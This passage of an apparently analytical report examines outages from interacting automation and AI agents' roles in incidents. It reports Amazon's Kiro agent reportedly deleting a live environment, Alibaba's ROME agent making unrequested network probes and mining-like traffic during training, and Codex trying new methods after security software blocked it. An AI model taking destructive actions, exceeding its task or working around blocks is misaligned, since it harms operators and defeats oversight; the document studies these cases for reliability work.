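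Cloudflare's crashes did not affect which part of the database ran the next query, so feedback did not drive the alternation, even though it looked like an oscillation. Engineers who mistook it for a feedback loop might have tried to slow the responders down, but a slower schedule would only have spaced the failures further apart.

The main fault did interact with other systems. Some customers were on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically attached information to every error, and with so many errors this used enough processor time to slow down responses. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overwhelmed Cloudflare's control panel from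 14:40 until 15:30, when engineers ended the overload by adding capacity.

### GitHub Pages, April 2026

GitHub Pages is a service that publishes websites from code stored on GitHub. On April 13, 2026, an automated tool deleted the DNS record of one of its storage machines while the machine was in use. GitHub (2026) traced the error to the tool's data source, which intermittently failed to return the record. The tool treated the record's absence as a sign that the machine no longer needed it.

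Nothing happened at first, because GitHub's servers kept temporary copies of the address. As these copies expired, more and more servers could no longer reach the storage machine. The errors lasted from 18:53 to 20:30 UTC. About 17.5 million requests failed, an average of 10.58% of all requests, with a peak of 12.77%. GitHub took about 53 minutes to detect the problem, more than half of the outage, because the errors increased gradually and its alerts did not cover this kind of failure well. Engineers then recreated the record, and service returned to normal.

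The failed requests did not affect the tool, so this was a chain rather than a loop. It closely resembles the start of the AWS outage, in which a clean-up program also deleted a live record because it had wrong information about whether the record was in use. A person would probably have distinguished between a source that reports no record and one that fails to answer properly, but GitHub's tool did not.

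### How common such failures are

Collections of incidents give a better idea than single cases of how often automated systems cause outages together. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) draws on public incident reports from large and small organisations and identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 of them. Retries helped to sustain more than half of these failures. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and load surges played a part in about 35% of the incidents. The outages lasted between 1.5 and about 73 hours. In more than half of the cases, operators recovered by reducing the load directly, as AWS's engineers did when they limited incoming work for EC2.

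Huang and colleagues looked specifically for metastable failures, so their 22 cases cannot be used to estimate what share of outages are metastable. The researchers do give a figure for AWS, where at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. Because that sample is small, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., 2023) examines failures that arise between systems. Each system may work correctly by its own standards, but the two handle something differently, such as the meaning of a value. Of 55 incidents at the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, 11 (20%) were of this kind. The paper also examines 120 such failures between open-source programs that companies often run together. About half came from data that two programs interpreted differently, and about a third from configuration or monitoring.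 Most of the others involved the calls that one program uses to control another.

GitHub's DNS tool would fit well among the disagreements about data. But a disagreement can cause a failure without starting a feedback loop, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many outages involve feedback loops. The two shares also can't be summed, because an outage can begin with a disagreement between systems and then become metastable. Together they suggest that interactions play a part in a substantial minority of large outages.

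### Hochstein's conjecture

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, Hochstein (2017) expects that once a system reaches a certain level of reliability, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or "unexpected behavior of a subsystem whose primary purpose was to improve reliability". He bases this on reading incident reports and gives three AWS outages as examples. In one, on February 28, 2017, an engineer was trying to find out why a storage service's billing system was slow. In an interview with InfoQ, Hochstein, who works on reliability at Airbnb, suggests this pattern occurs because features that add reliability also add complexity, which gives parts more ways to interact unexpectedly.

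The four outages support the conjecture to different degrees.

| Outage | Candidate subsystem | Its part in the outage | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Redundant DNS workers; automatic failover | Deleted the live record; removed healthy capacity | Clear |
| Microsoft 365 | Redistribution of traffic from failed servers | Spread a failure that began with a defect | Partial |
| Cloudflare | Limit on the number of features | Turned an oversized file into a crash | Doubtful |
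| GitHub Pages | Tool that manages DNS records | Deleted the live record | Doubtful |

AWS built three independent workers specifically for resilience, and the collision could not have happened with only one. At Microsoft, a reliability mechanism made the outage large but did not start it. Whether the other two cases fit the conjecture depends on what counts as a reliability subsystem. Cloudflare's limit prevents the software from using too much memory, but Cloudflare describes it mainly as a way to improve performance. A tool that removes old DNS records might exist for reliability or just for tidiness. If such cases count, hardly any outage would contradict the conjecture, so it would be hard to test.

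The four outages are also a biased sample, because each is an example of interacting automation. GitHub's report for April 2026 is a fairer test, since it covers ten incidents of very different sizes. In about four of them, something meant to protect or steady the service contributed to the failure: the DNS tool at GitHub Pages, a rate limiter in two incidents with the coding assistant Copilot, and a new traffic-balancing mechanism that caused DNS servers to fail on April 23. The others had causes such as a configuration change, a failed replacement of credentials and a flood of requests from programs copying data. Four in ten is a large share, but it is less than the "most" in Hochstein's conjecture. However, the conjecture concerns major incidents in very reliable systems, and a service with ten incidents in a month may not qualify.

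Another difficulty is that large services contain so much software for retries, failover, health checks and scaling that some of it could be involved in many outages by chance. The conjecture would be more informative if reliability software were involved in major outages more often than its share of the system would predict, but nobody seems to have measured that.

Even so, the conjecture is useful for deciding where to look. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) applies it to retries that made an outage in August 2026 worse, but stresses that retries usually improve availability. The conjecture therefore suggests testing such features under the conditions in which they are supposed to help, rather than removing them. AWS's health checks and Microsoft's automated recovery failed to help their operators under those conditions.

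### Masked faults and cross-purposes in aviation

Aviation dealt with interacting automation long before cloud computing. David Woods, who studies how people and automated systems work together, took much of his evidence from cockpits. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) describes a pattern called decompensation, in which a system compensates for a growing disturbance, so its performance looks almost normal, until it runs out of capacity and fails suddenly.

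An autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985, one of the four engines of China Airlines Flight 006 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot counteracted the resulting pull to one side, and the crew did not realise how far the controls had moved. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Temporary copies of DNS records had a similar effect at GitHub Pages. They kept websites working after the tool had deleted the record. This helped visitors but delayed and weakened the signs that something was wrong. An engineer who watched only the error rate would have had no reason to intervene right after the deletion, when its cause was easiest to identify.

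Woods and Branlat also describe systems whose parts work at cross-purposes, where each part acts sensibly toward its own goal but together they defeat the larger one. The crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya in 1994 is an example. The co-pilot accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew kept pushing the nose down to land, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. Later, a separate stall protection system detected that the nose was too high and increased engine thrust. More speed normally helps prevent a stall, but with the tail in that position, the added thrust raised the nose further. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

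The protection reacted correctly to the angle it measured, but another automated system had helped to create that angle. AWS's failover similarly reacted to health checks that failed on healthy equipment. The comparison has limits, because pilots continuously watch a handful of automated systems, whereas a cloud company runs far more than its engineers could watch. Masked faults are probably harder to notice in a data centre, although engineers usually have more time to react than a flight crew.

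### What outage reports leave out

Operators choose which outages to describe. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has broad and significant effects on customers, for example when a large share of the commands that control a service fail. A loop that harmed a single customer, or that stopped after ten minutes, would not qualify. GitHub's monthly reports include smaller incidents. The April report describes a 28-minute fault that caused errors for 127 website users and 4,297 API users.

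Operators also choose how to explain an outage, and their explanations can change. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing gateway capacity to an unrelated problem on the previous day, but in its final report it attributed it to planned maintenance. Both may be true, but the first explanation would mean that the cascade began with an earlier failure, and the second that it began with routine work. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, doubts that a company of Microsoft's size can be self-critical enough. Heer adds that Microsoft sells AI tools for software development, so a report that ruled them out as a partial cause would be hard to trust. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that such tools played a part. Heer wrote before Microsoft had published either report and thought it too early to speculate about causes.

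The largest gap in the evidence concerns outages that automation prevented, because when failover works, customers notice little and nobody writes a public report. The published cases include only a few details about such successes. During the Microsoft outage, Teams and the file services OneDrive and SharePoint could move traffic to another gateway, but Exchange Online could not do so on the same scale. During GitHub's DNS failure of April 23, cached records helped limit the damage to 5% to 7% of traffic. To judge whether reliability software prevents more downtime than it causes, researchers would also need to know how often it works, which operators rarely publish.

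## Outages and alarms in which AI agents took part

Five episodes from 2025 and 2026 involved AI agents or AI models more directly than the outages at AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare. An agent can take part in an outage without its language model deciding anything, because the software around the model also sends requests, fetches credentials and waits in queues. For the study of feedback loops, it matters whether a language model chose an action that contributed to the outage or alarm, and whether an automated responder's reaction changed what the model did next.

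### A rate limiter stops GitHub's coding agent, April 2026

GitHub's Copilot coding agent is an AI agent that works on developers' tasks in sessions on GitHub's servers. On April 9, 2026, four waves of delays affected about 84% of requests for new sessions. GitHub describes two overlapping incidents, one from 09:05 to 19:05 UTC and another from 16:05 to 20:36. At the worst point, a session waited 54 minutes to start, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds. About 22,700 automated jobs started late or failed to start.

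The cause was a bug in a rate limiter. When one installation (one customer's authorised copy of an application) exceeded its allowance, the limiter restricted every user instead of only that installation. An update to a client program had also tripled or quadrupled requests to one internal address, which used up the allowance sooner. GitHub does not say how close to the limit the traffic was before the update. If it had been at 30% of the limit, the update would have raised it to between 90% and 120% without any increase in the number of people using the agent.

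In the later incident, an internal service exceeded its own rate limit. A cache bug kept the service marked as limited after the time window had ended, so the outage kept coming back. Engineers noticed the problem within 15 minutes. They ended it by switching off the faulty cache and using separate credentials for each installation. The waiting jobs then ran.

This resembles a lockout, but an outdated record kept the users blocked, and GitHub does not mention any reaction by their programs that prolonged the block. There is also no sign that a model's decision contributed. The delayed sessions had not started, so their agents had not chosen any actions, and GitHub attributes the extra requests to client software. The case shows that one faulty responder can stop thousands of agents at once, but it provides little evidence of how an agent behaves when a rate limiter refuses its requests in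 the middle of a task.

### A retry loop in Copilot's client software, August 2026

On August 17, 2026, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak, and a data centre in the central United States could not keep up. The trouble began when a sidecar, a helper program that handles network connections for the main service, reached its limit on simultaneous connections. The autoscaler did not add capacity because its policy measured only the load on the main service.

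As requests backed up, four load balancers reached their limit on tracked connections. GitHub's identity checks for users and programs passed through them, so failures appeared in many services at once. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* gives peak error rates of about 20% for web and API traffic and about 50% for some downloads. Engineers moved some traffic to a data centre in Northern Virginia, which helped somewhat, but automatic retries kept adding load. Stopping the load-balancing programs on the four saturated machines helped much more. Most services were working normally by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the outage began.

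Copilot did not fully recover until 21:02. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, needs a temporary credential called a token to use Copilot. When replies to token requests slowed, a bug made VS Code send many extra requests after a failure. Token requests rose from the usual 7,000 to 9,000 a second to between 70,000 and 100,000, according to GitHub figures quoted in Hochstein's post. The extra requests overloaded the token service, which caused more failures and more retries, so this was a metastable failure.

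The bug was in the editor on users' computers, and Hochstein points out that nobody can distribute a fix quickly enough to end an outage. GitHub's engineers therefore had to act on the servers. They made the load balancers refuse certain token requests before those requests reached the token service, then let the traffic back in one location at a time. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, confirms in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that engineers had to control the retries before they could safely restore traffic.

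An example with an invented capacity shows why they could not simply remove the block. Suppose the token service can answer 25,000 requests a second. Normal demand is 8,000, but the editors are now retrying and send 80,000. If they all return at once, most requests fail and the editors keep retrying. If only a fifth return, they send 16,000 requests a second, which the service can answer, and once they have tokens they send only 1,600. The next fifth then brings the total to 17,600. The last fifth brings it to 22,400, still within capacity, before demand settles at 8,000. Readmitting half of the editors at once would bring 40,000 requests a second and restart the loop.

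The engineers also reduced retries in GitHub's gateway, which passes requests on to internal services. They made this change through a pull request, GitHub's mechanism for proposing code changes, while the outage was disrupting pull requests and other services. Hochstein wonders whether the outage made the repair harder, but GitHub's account does not settle this.

Of the five episodes, August 17 is the clearest example of a complete feedback loop, but no model made a decision in it. Ordinary program code in VS Code made the retries, and the requests were for permission to use a model. The AI product's client software played the part in the loop that an agent's decisions would play in the laptop example.

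AI agents may also have contributed to the peak in traffic. Fedorov reports that monthly commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. He attributes the pressure on GitHub's systems to this growth, but does not estimate how much of the growth comes from agents. GitHub's planned repairs include correcting the autoscaler's policy and introducing retry budgets, which limit the extra traffic from retries.

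Three days later, a smaller outage left people with outdated information about their agents. According to GitHub, a database that stores the status and results of Copilot agent tasks failed in one region of a cloud provider. The agents finished their work, but their status lagged behind for users in at least 54 organisations. Engineers first tried to fail over to another region, but a storage setting prevented the change from taking effect. A person or an operations agent who relied on the old status could have restarted finished tasks and added to the load, though GitHub does not report that anyone did. Such a restart would be a correction based on a late reading, as in the server model.

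### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the computing resources and settings in which a service runs), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

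Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says that the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. In further statements quoted by The Decoder, Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with them.

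The two explanations are compatible, because either tighter permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage on its own. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer who asks an agent to fix something may not expect it to choose deletion. Outsiders cannot tell from Amazon's statements whether AI tools make such mistakes more often than people do, because the statements do not give the number of changes each makes or how many go wrong.

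None of these accounts mentions another automated system that reacted to Kiro or that Kiro reacted to. Deleting a live environment would normally cause health checks to fail and alerts to fire, so some automated reaction seems likely. But the accounts do not establish whether Kiro deleted the environment in a single step or took further steps after reading a responder's output. If the Financial Times' sources are right that a model's decision was part of the cause, this case is important for the safety of agents in general, but it is weak evidence for a feedback loop between an agent and a responder.

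The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon says this outage did not affect a service that AWS customers use, and the public accounts contain too little detail to tell whether a feedback loop was involved.

### Firewall alerts during the training of ROME

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an AI agent called ROME when a firewall reacted to it. Their technical report on ROME, *Let It Flow*, appeared at the end of 2025. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewards for good results change how it acts later. During these attempts, ROME could run commands and programs.

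One morning, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security policy violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with task attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. Nothing in the tasks called for this traffic.

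People then studied the behaviour and added safety-focused examples to the agent's training. Here the model's own actions set off an automated responder, which did not happen in either of the large GitHub outages. The researchers describe a slow feedback path, from the firewall's alerts to people and from people to the agent's later training. They do not describe the faster, direct path, in which the agent would have read a refusal from the firewall and chosen its next action accordingly.

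The researchers learned of the activity from the firewall rather than from their own monitoring of the training. A company that had silenced alerts from its training servers to avoid false alarms might have missed it. This is a reason to keep automated defenses like this one active around agents, even though their reactions can form part of a harmful loop.

The initial diagnosis also matters, because an intruder and an agent require different fixes. Blocking an outside address can stop an intruder, but an agent in training may find another route or repeat the behaviour in the next run. The researchers needed both the firewall's records and the agent's to tell which they were dealing with.

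### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

Several important American organisations had outages within a few days in mid-November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide on November 13. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts on November 16, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. By November 17, the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, had lost the use of a classified internal network. A Microsoft 365 outage in the same period had a different cause.

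Some officials and executives blamed the outages on hurried software patches for flaws that AI had found. If they are right, the outages are part of a slow feedback loop that runs through people. An AI model finds many flaws in an organisation's software. The staff fear that attackers have similar models, so they install patches quickly and test them less, and some of the patches break something.

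This is a feedback loop only if the patches or the outages also affect the next round. Attackers can learn about flaws from the patches themselves, which increases the pressure to install the next ones quickly. A faulty patch can also require a further patch. An outage could instead weaken the loop, because an organisation that has just had one may slow down and test more carefully. Reports from November support the path from AI to patches to outages much better than they support any path back.

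#### The evidence for rushed patches

The NSA case has the most specific explanation. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and several other sources traced the outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA mentioned only a temporary problem during "scheduled routine maintenance". *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by November 20 the network seemed to be working again, according to people familiar with it.

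Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI finds flaws at "unprecedented speed" and creates pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) quotes his caution that investigators still needed to find out exactly what had happened. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Warner's team went further and linked the NSA outage and the bank outages to botched patches for such flaws.

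For the banks, the best evidence is a statement by Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that he attributed recent glitches to AI-related security patching in real time. As the head of an affected bank, he was in a position to know, but it was also convenient for him to present an outage as a side effect of good security. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress a similar explanation. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats that report without having verified it.

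The number of patches has grown. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

More fixes would cause more outages even if each were as safe as before. Suppose one fix in a thousand causes a serious fault and the faults are independent. With 170 fixes a month, the chance of at least one serious fault is about 16%. With 1,400, it is about 75%, or about 94% if haste doubles the risk of each fix. These probabilities are only illustrative, because companies install many of Microsoft's fixes together as one update and do not use every product the fixes cover.

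#### Other explanations

The outages may have little in common. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said they had different causes. Clayton attributed the NSA outage to patching and told a House committee that the events were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). These positions are consistent with each other, and organisations can fail separately for technical reasons while all working under the same pressure.

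Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports the organisations' own explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks. A faulty patch could have introduced that bug, but so could any other change. The aviation agency said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures were decades old. Her objection is strongest against the claim that AI explains all of the week's incidents, since a patch hurried out under new pressure could still start a familiar kind of cascade.

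The number of outages also depends on the period measured. Downdetector, which collects complaints about websites and apps, received almost 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five. Complaints rise when an outage affects a service with many users, so the high weekly total may reflect which services failed more than how many did. If patches had made large outages much more common, the 30-day count would probably have risen, although one month is a small sample.

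David Woods, whose research on cockpit automation also applies to software, offered Walker a broader explanation. He said organisations were removing cross-checks, stress tests and other safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. On this view, AI speeds up change, but people decide to test less.

#### Disruption as the price of closing the flaws

Cliff Steinhauer of the nonprofit National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that the volume of fixes puts pressure on staff and that some fixes break things. In Forlini's article, Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of flaws and patches to peak and then fall as organisations correct the underlying problems.

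Amit Shah, the head of InstaLILY AI, instead blames the outages on poor implementation. He argues that an AI tool may find a flaw without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch may see only the recommendation. Steinhauer's comparison supports repairing the bridge but leaves open how to do it. A transport agency can announce a closure and keep other routes open, and a bank can install a patch on a few machines first. The main disagreement is over how long an organisation can safely wait. A two-day delay for testing may do little harm if attackers need weeks to exploit a flaw, but a great deal if they need hours.

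The peak Steinhauer expects also depends on how quickly new flaws appear. Walker notes that AI lets people write software faster and that reviewers have become a bottleneck. If new code adds flaws as fast as staff remove old ones, the number of patches could stay high for years.

The government's first response would slow the feedback loop slightly. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said officials would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Advance notice could help organisations avoid changing connected systems at the same time, but it could also alert attackers if the details leaked.

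In this slow loop, AI models supplied information, and people apparently decided what to patch and when. Forlini notes that it remains unclear what information the tools gave them or whether the tools recommended many changes at once. The delay between finding a flaw and patching it gives people time to intervene, which they would not have in a loop lasting seconds, but the pressure of the deadline may lead them not to use it.

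### How much of a loop each case contains

A full loop driven by an agent's decisions requires four steps. The agent chooses an action, a responder reacts to it, the reaction reaches the agent, and the agent chooses another action that continues the disturbance.

| Case | Part played by AI | Responder involved | Loop in the public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 9 | Client software and waiting agent sessions | Rate limiter | None; a faulty cache prolonged the outage |
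| GitHub, August 17 | Client software for Copilot | Autoscaler and load balancers | Complete, but without a model's decision |
| Kiro | A reported decision to delete an environment | None known | None |
| ROME | The agent's own actions in training | Firewall | Partial; the return path ran through people |
| November patches | Discovery of flaws | None known | Slow and only partly documented |

Every link in the feedback loop has occurred somewhere, except an agent making a decision in direct reaction to a responder. That link is plausible, since Sophos has recorded coding agents trying another method after endpoint protection blocked them. But these cases do not show how often the links form a complete loop, because each comes from a different company with different permissions and defences.

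None of the five accounts documents an outage in which an agent and a responder repeatedly reacted to each other through the agent's own decisions. Other public reports might, and companies may have had such outages without recognising or describing them. Amazon classified the Kiro outage as an access-control error, and Alibaba's researchers recognised the agent's role only after comparing two sets of records. Demonstrating a full loop would require a chronological record of the agent's commands, the responder's actions and the messages the agent received in between. The public accounts of these cases do not include all three.

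## What security and ticketing records show

Security products and ticketing systems log what they detect and how they respond, so their records can show parts of feedback loops that never caused an outage. The most useful public records on AI agents come from Sophos, which published an analysis of its own product's detections in July 2026. Other companies and individual users have described smaller cases, some from long before AI agents existed.

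### What Sophos counted

Sophos examined seven days of detections from June 2026 on Windows computers. It selected the ones "downstream" of an AI agent, meaning that the agent had started the suspicious program directly or through other programs. Sophos counted unique machines. If an agent triggers one kind of rule 500 times on a laptop, the laptop counts once. This keeps a single agent from dominating the results, but it also hides repetition, which matters most for a feedback loop.

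An agent gets an error to react to only when a rule blocks its action. Silent rules log the action without blocking it, but their detections can still contribute to a loop if other software adds them up and acts later.

Credential access, or attempts to reach stored passwords and similar secrets, accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits. Execution, or running code in ways that intruders favour, accounted for 28.8%. Of the silent hits, 38.5% involved evasion of defences, 34.0% network contact of the kind attackers use to control a machine, and 11.1% execution.

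A machine that triggered rules in two categories presumably counts once in each, so 56.2% is not the share of machines with a credential alert. Sophos gives no totals, but its rounded percentages suggest small ones. The shares for the three largest blocking categories fit counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, the smallest total that works; the next is 146. Its shares for four credential-access rules similarly fit a total of 47. This could be a coincidence, but percentages from thousands of machines would rarely match such small totals. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the company has more than 625,000 customer organisations, so either such blocks were rare or the analysis covered only a sample.

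The most common credential rule fires when a program decrypts the private data that a browser stores. In Sophos' example, Claude Code did this through GStack, a popular add-on that lets coding agents operate a browser. Sophos considers the action almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule should have fired, because malware that steals passwords does the same thing. In another case, a user had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, and the agent closed the browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials.

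Other alarms had less to do with risk. One rule, more than five years old, detects a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands. AI agents happen to format some of their commands in a similar way, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

### Why a change of method looks like an intruder

The laptop example began with a real case, in which endpoint protection blocked OpenAI's Codex from downloading a Python installer. According to Sophos' record, Codex tried again one second later with a different destination for the file, and the same rule blocked it. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, which also failed. Within three seconds it switched to another built-in tool, which a different rule blocked.

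Sophos does not explain the ten-minute pause or say whether Codex later gave up, asked the developer for help or got the installer.

Defenders treat a switch to a new method right after a block as a sign of an intruder, because it suggests that someone is reading the results and choosing what to try next, which a simple script does not do. AI agents also switch methods after a block, so the switch no longer indicates hostile intent.

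Some products respond to this kind of evidence with stronger measures. Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection mode starts when the software detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack. According to Murray, in *Sophos Endpoint*, the software then blocks actions that are usually benign but that attackers commonly abuse. This would block more of a coding agent's ordinary methods and give it more reasons to look for others.

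About 4.1% of the blocking hits in the June data came from machines where this mode had engaged. If the total was 73, that is three machines. In every such case that Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program with a poor reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Sophos doesn't say what triggered the mode. It could have been the agents' earlier blocked attempts or something unrelated, so the data don't establish that an agent caused the stricter treatment.

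A detection rule from the security company Elastic (2026) explicitly ties suspicion to the variety of detections under one AI agent. Two different detections produce a critical alert with a risk score of 99, while twenty repetitions of the same detection count as one and produce no alert.

The rule runs every five minutes and checks the previous nine minutes, so a single check always covers two detections up to four minutes apart but can't cover two more than nine minutes apart. Codex switched tools within three seconds. If Elastic's software had raised a separate detection for each tool, the switch would have produced a critical alert, while further attempts with the original tool would not have. The rule only raises an alert, but a company could have a response playbook that isolates any machine with a critical alert.

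### What the counts leave out

Sophos does not report how many machines were running AI agents. If 73 machines had a blocked action, the problem would be common among 1,000 machines with agents but rare among 100,000. Sophos also doesn't report a false positive rate, although it regards most of its examples as probably harmless. It doesn't say whether any block led to the later steps of a feedback loop, such as a quarantine, an isolated machine or a ticket, so the study can show how a loop might begin but not whether one was ever completed.

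*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports data from Intezer, which sells software that automatically sorts security alerts. Of about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations, roughly 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks. No organisation's own agent had caused a confirmed compromise. The real attacks were mainly fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

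The 94.1% figure is not exactly the false-positive rate for agents, because such emails count as AI-related alerts. But for the detections that AI activity set off most often, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign, depending on the detection, which also suggests a high false-positive rate.

Fishbein also reports that Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the alerts automatically, passed 5.4% (roughly 3,900) to a person, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Closing most alerts without an analyst should keep many potential loops short. But closing an alert doesn't reverse a block on the developer's computer, so the agent still receives the error and may try another method.

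A coding agent setting up a command-line environment triggered a single detection at one customer that produced 55% of all the alerts Intezer's software classified as critical. Sophos' method would have counted each affected machine once and missed the volume of alerts. Counting every alert makes a problem at one customer look widespread, so a study of feedback loops would need both counts.

The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Some of this increase may come from new Intezer customers, but Fishbein also reports that AI's share of all alerts rose every month, which new customers alone would not explain as easily.

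Neither company reports how many actions the agents attempted, so their data cannot show whether alerts tend to multiply or die out.

### When defences act against the wrong target

Security software caused lockouts by mistake long before AI agents existed. On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that mistook a core Windows file for a virus. Once the software quarantined the file, computers could shut down, crash or lose their network connection (Newton, 2010, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*).

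Many of the machines restarted repeatedly. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010), the error was hard to undo because McAfee's central management tool, which had helped spread the faulty update through company networks, could not deliver the correction to machines that were no longer on the network. Staff often had to repair them one at a time. Some readers reported thousands of machines out of action. A staff member at one organisation wrote that sending each update to a test group of computers first had served them well.

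The defence had cut the connection that people needed to reverse its mistake. Microsoft Defender avoids this problem by still allowing its own management traffic when it isolates a machine.

In 2026, users reported that security software had quarantined or blocked coding agents. A post on Google's developer forum, *False Positive*, reports that SentinelOne's endpoint protection treated Google's Antigravity agent as ransomware, probably because the agent ran commands and changed files so quickly. The company's administrators refused to make an exception until the program's reputation had improved worldwide. Another post on that forum, *Malwarebytes is quarantining the Antigravity extension this morning*, reports that an antivirus update removed some of the agent's files without notification, so the agent stopped responding.

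*Windows Defender flags Codex computer-use helper as Trojan:Win32/ClickFix.DE!MTB* describes a case closer to a loop with a program that restarts by itself. In July 2026, Defender repeatedly blocked a helper program that Codex appeared to run at the end of its turns. The user who reported this saw it on a second computer too, and another user had the identical file flagged. The reports suggest that Codex's software kept launching the helper and Defender kept blocking it, but there is no sign in them that the model detected the blocks or changed its plans because of them. These accounts from individual users show that such blocks happen, but they provide little evidence of how often.

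An attacker can also cause a defensive system to act against innocent parties. The Tor network hides the origin of internet traffic by passing it through volunteer-run relays. In October 2024, someone began sending connection attempts to computers around the world, using the addresses of Tor relays as forged return addresses. This works because a sender can put any return address on the first packet of a connection. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker specifically targeted networks that detect intrusions and send complaints, some of them automatically.

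The complaints went to the companies hosting the relays, some of which blocked or suspended the relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), written for the Tor Project, reports that a few relays went offline temporarily and that Tor's users noticed nothing. Investigators found the source and shut it down on November 7, although some relay operators later reported more forged traffic.

No AI agent took part, but the same trick could be used against any firewall that automatically blocks an address after a suspicious connection attempt, or against an operations agent that blocks addresses based on a firewall's alerts. The attacker needs only a good guess about how the victim's systems react, not access to them.

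### Ticketing systems that answer one another

Ticketing and email systems have a long history of loops. According to BoldDesk, which makes helpdesk software, a loop usually starts when a helpdesk sends a notification, the recipient's system answers automatically, and the helpdesk replies to that answer. If every message produces exactly one reply, the loop gain is 1 and the exchange continues at a steady rate until something outside the loop stops it. If a mailing list or a second rule produces two replies to each message, the number of messages doubles every round and exceeds a thousand after ten rounds.

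In an online discussion that frontpage reproduces, one programmer recalls two helpdesks that acknowledged each other's acknowledgements for over an hour, creating a few hundred tickets. Another recalls a company where every email to the support team opened a ticket and every new ticket triggered an email to the team. JHarlowe (2025) describes a more recent loop in *autoresponder emails from customers creating ticket loops*, where two support platforms were "locked in an auto response battle" even though a filter for automatic replies was on.

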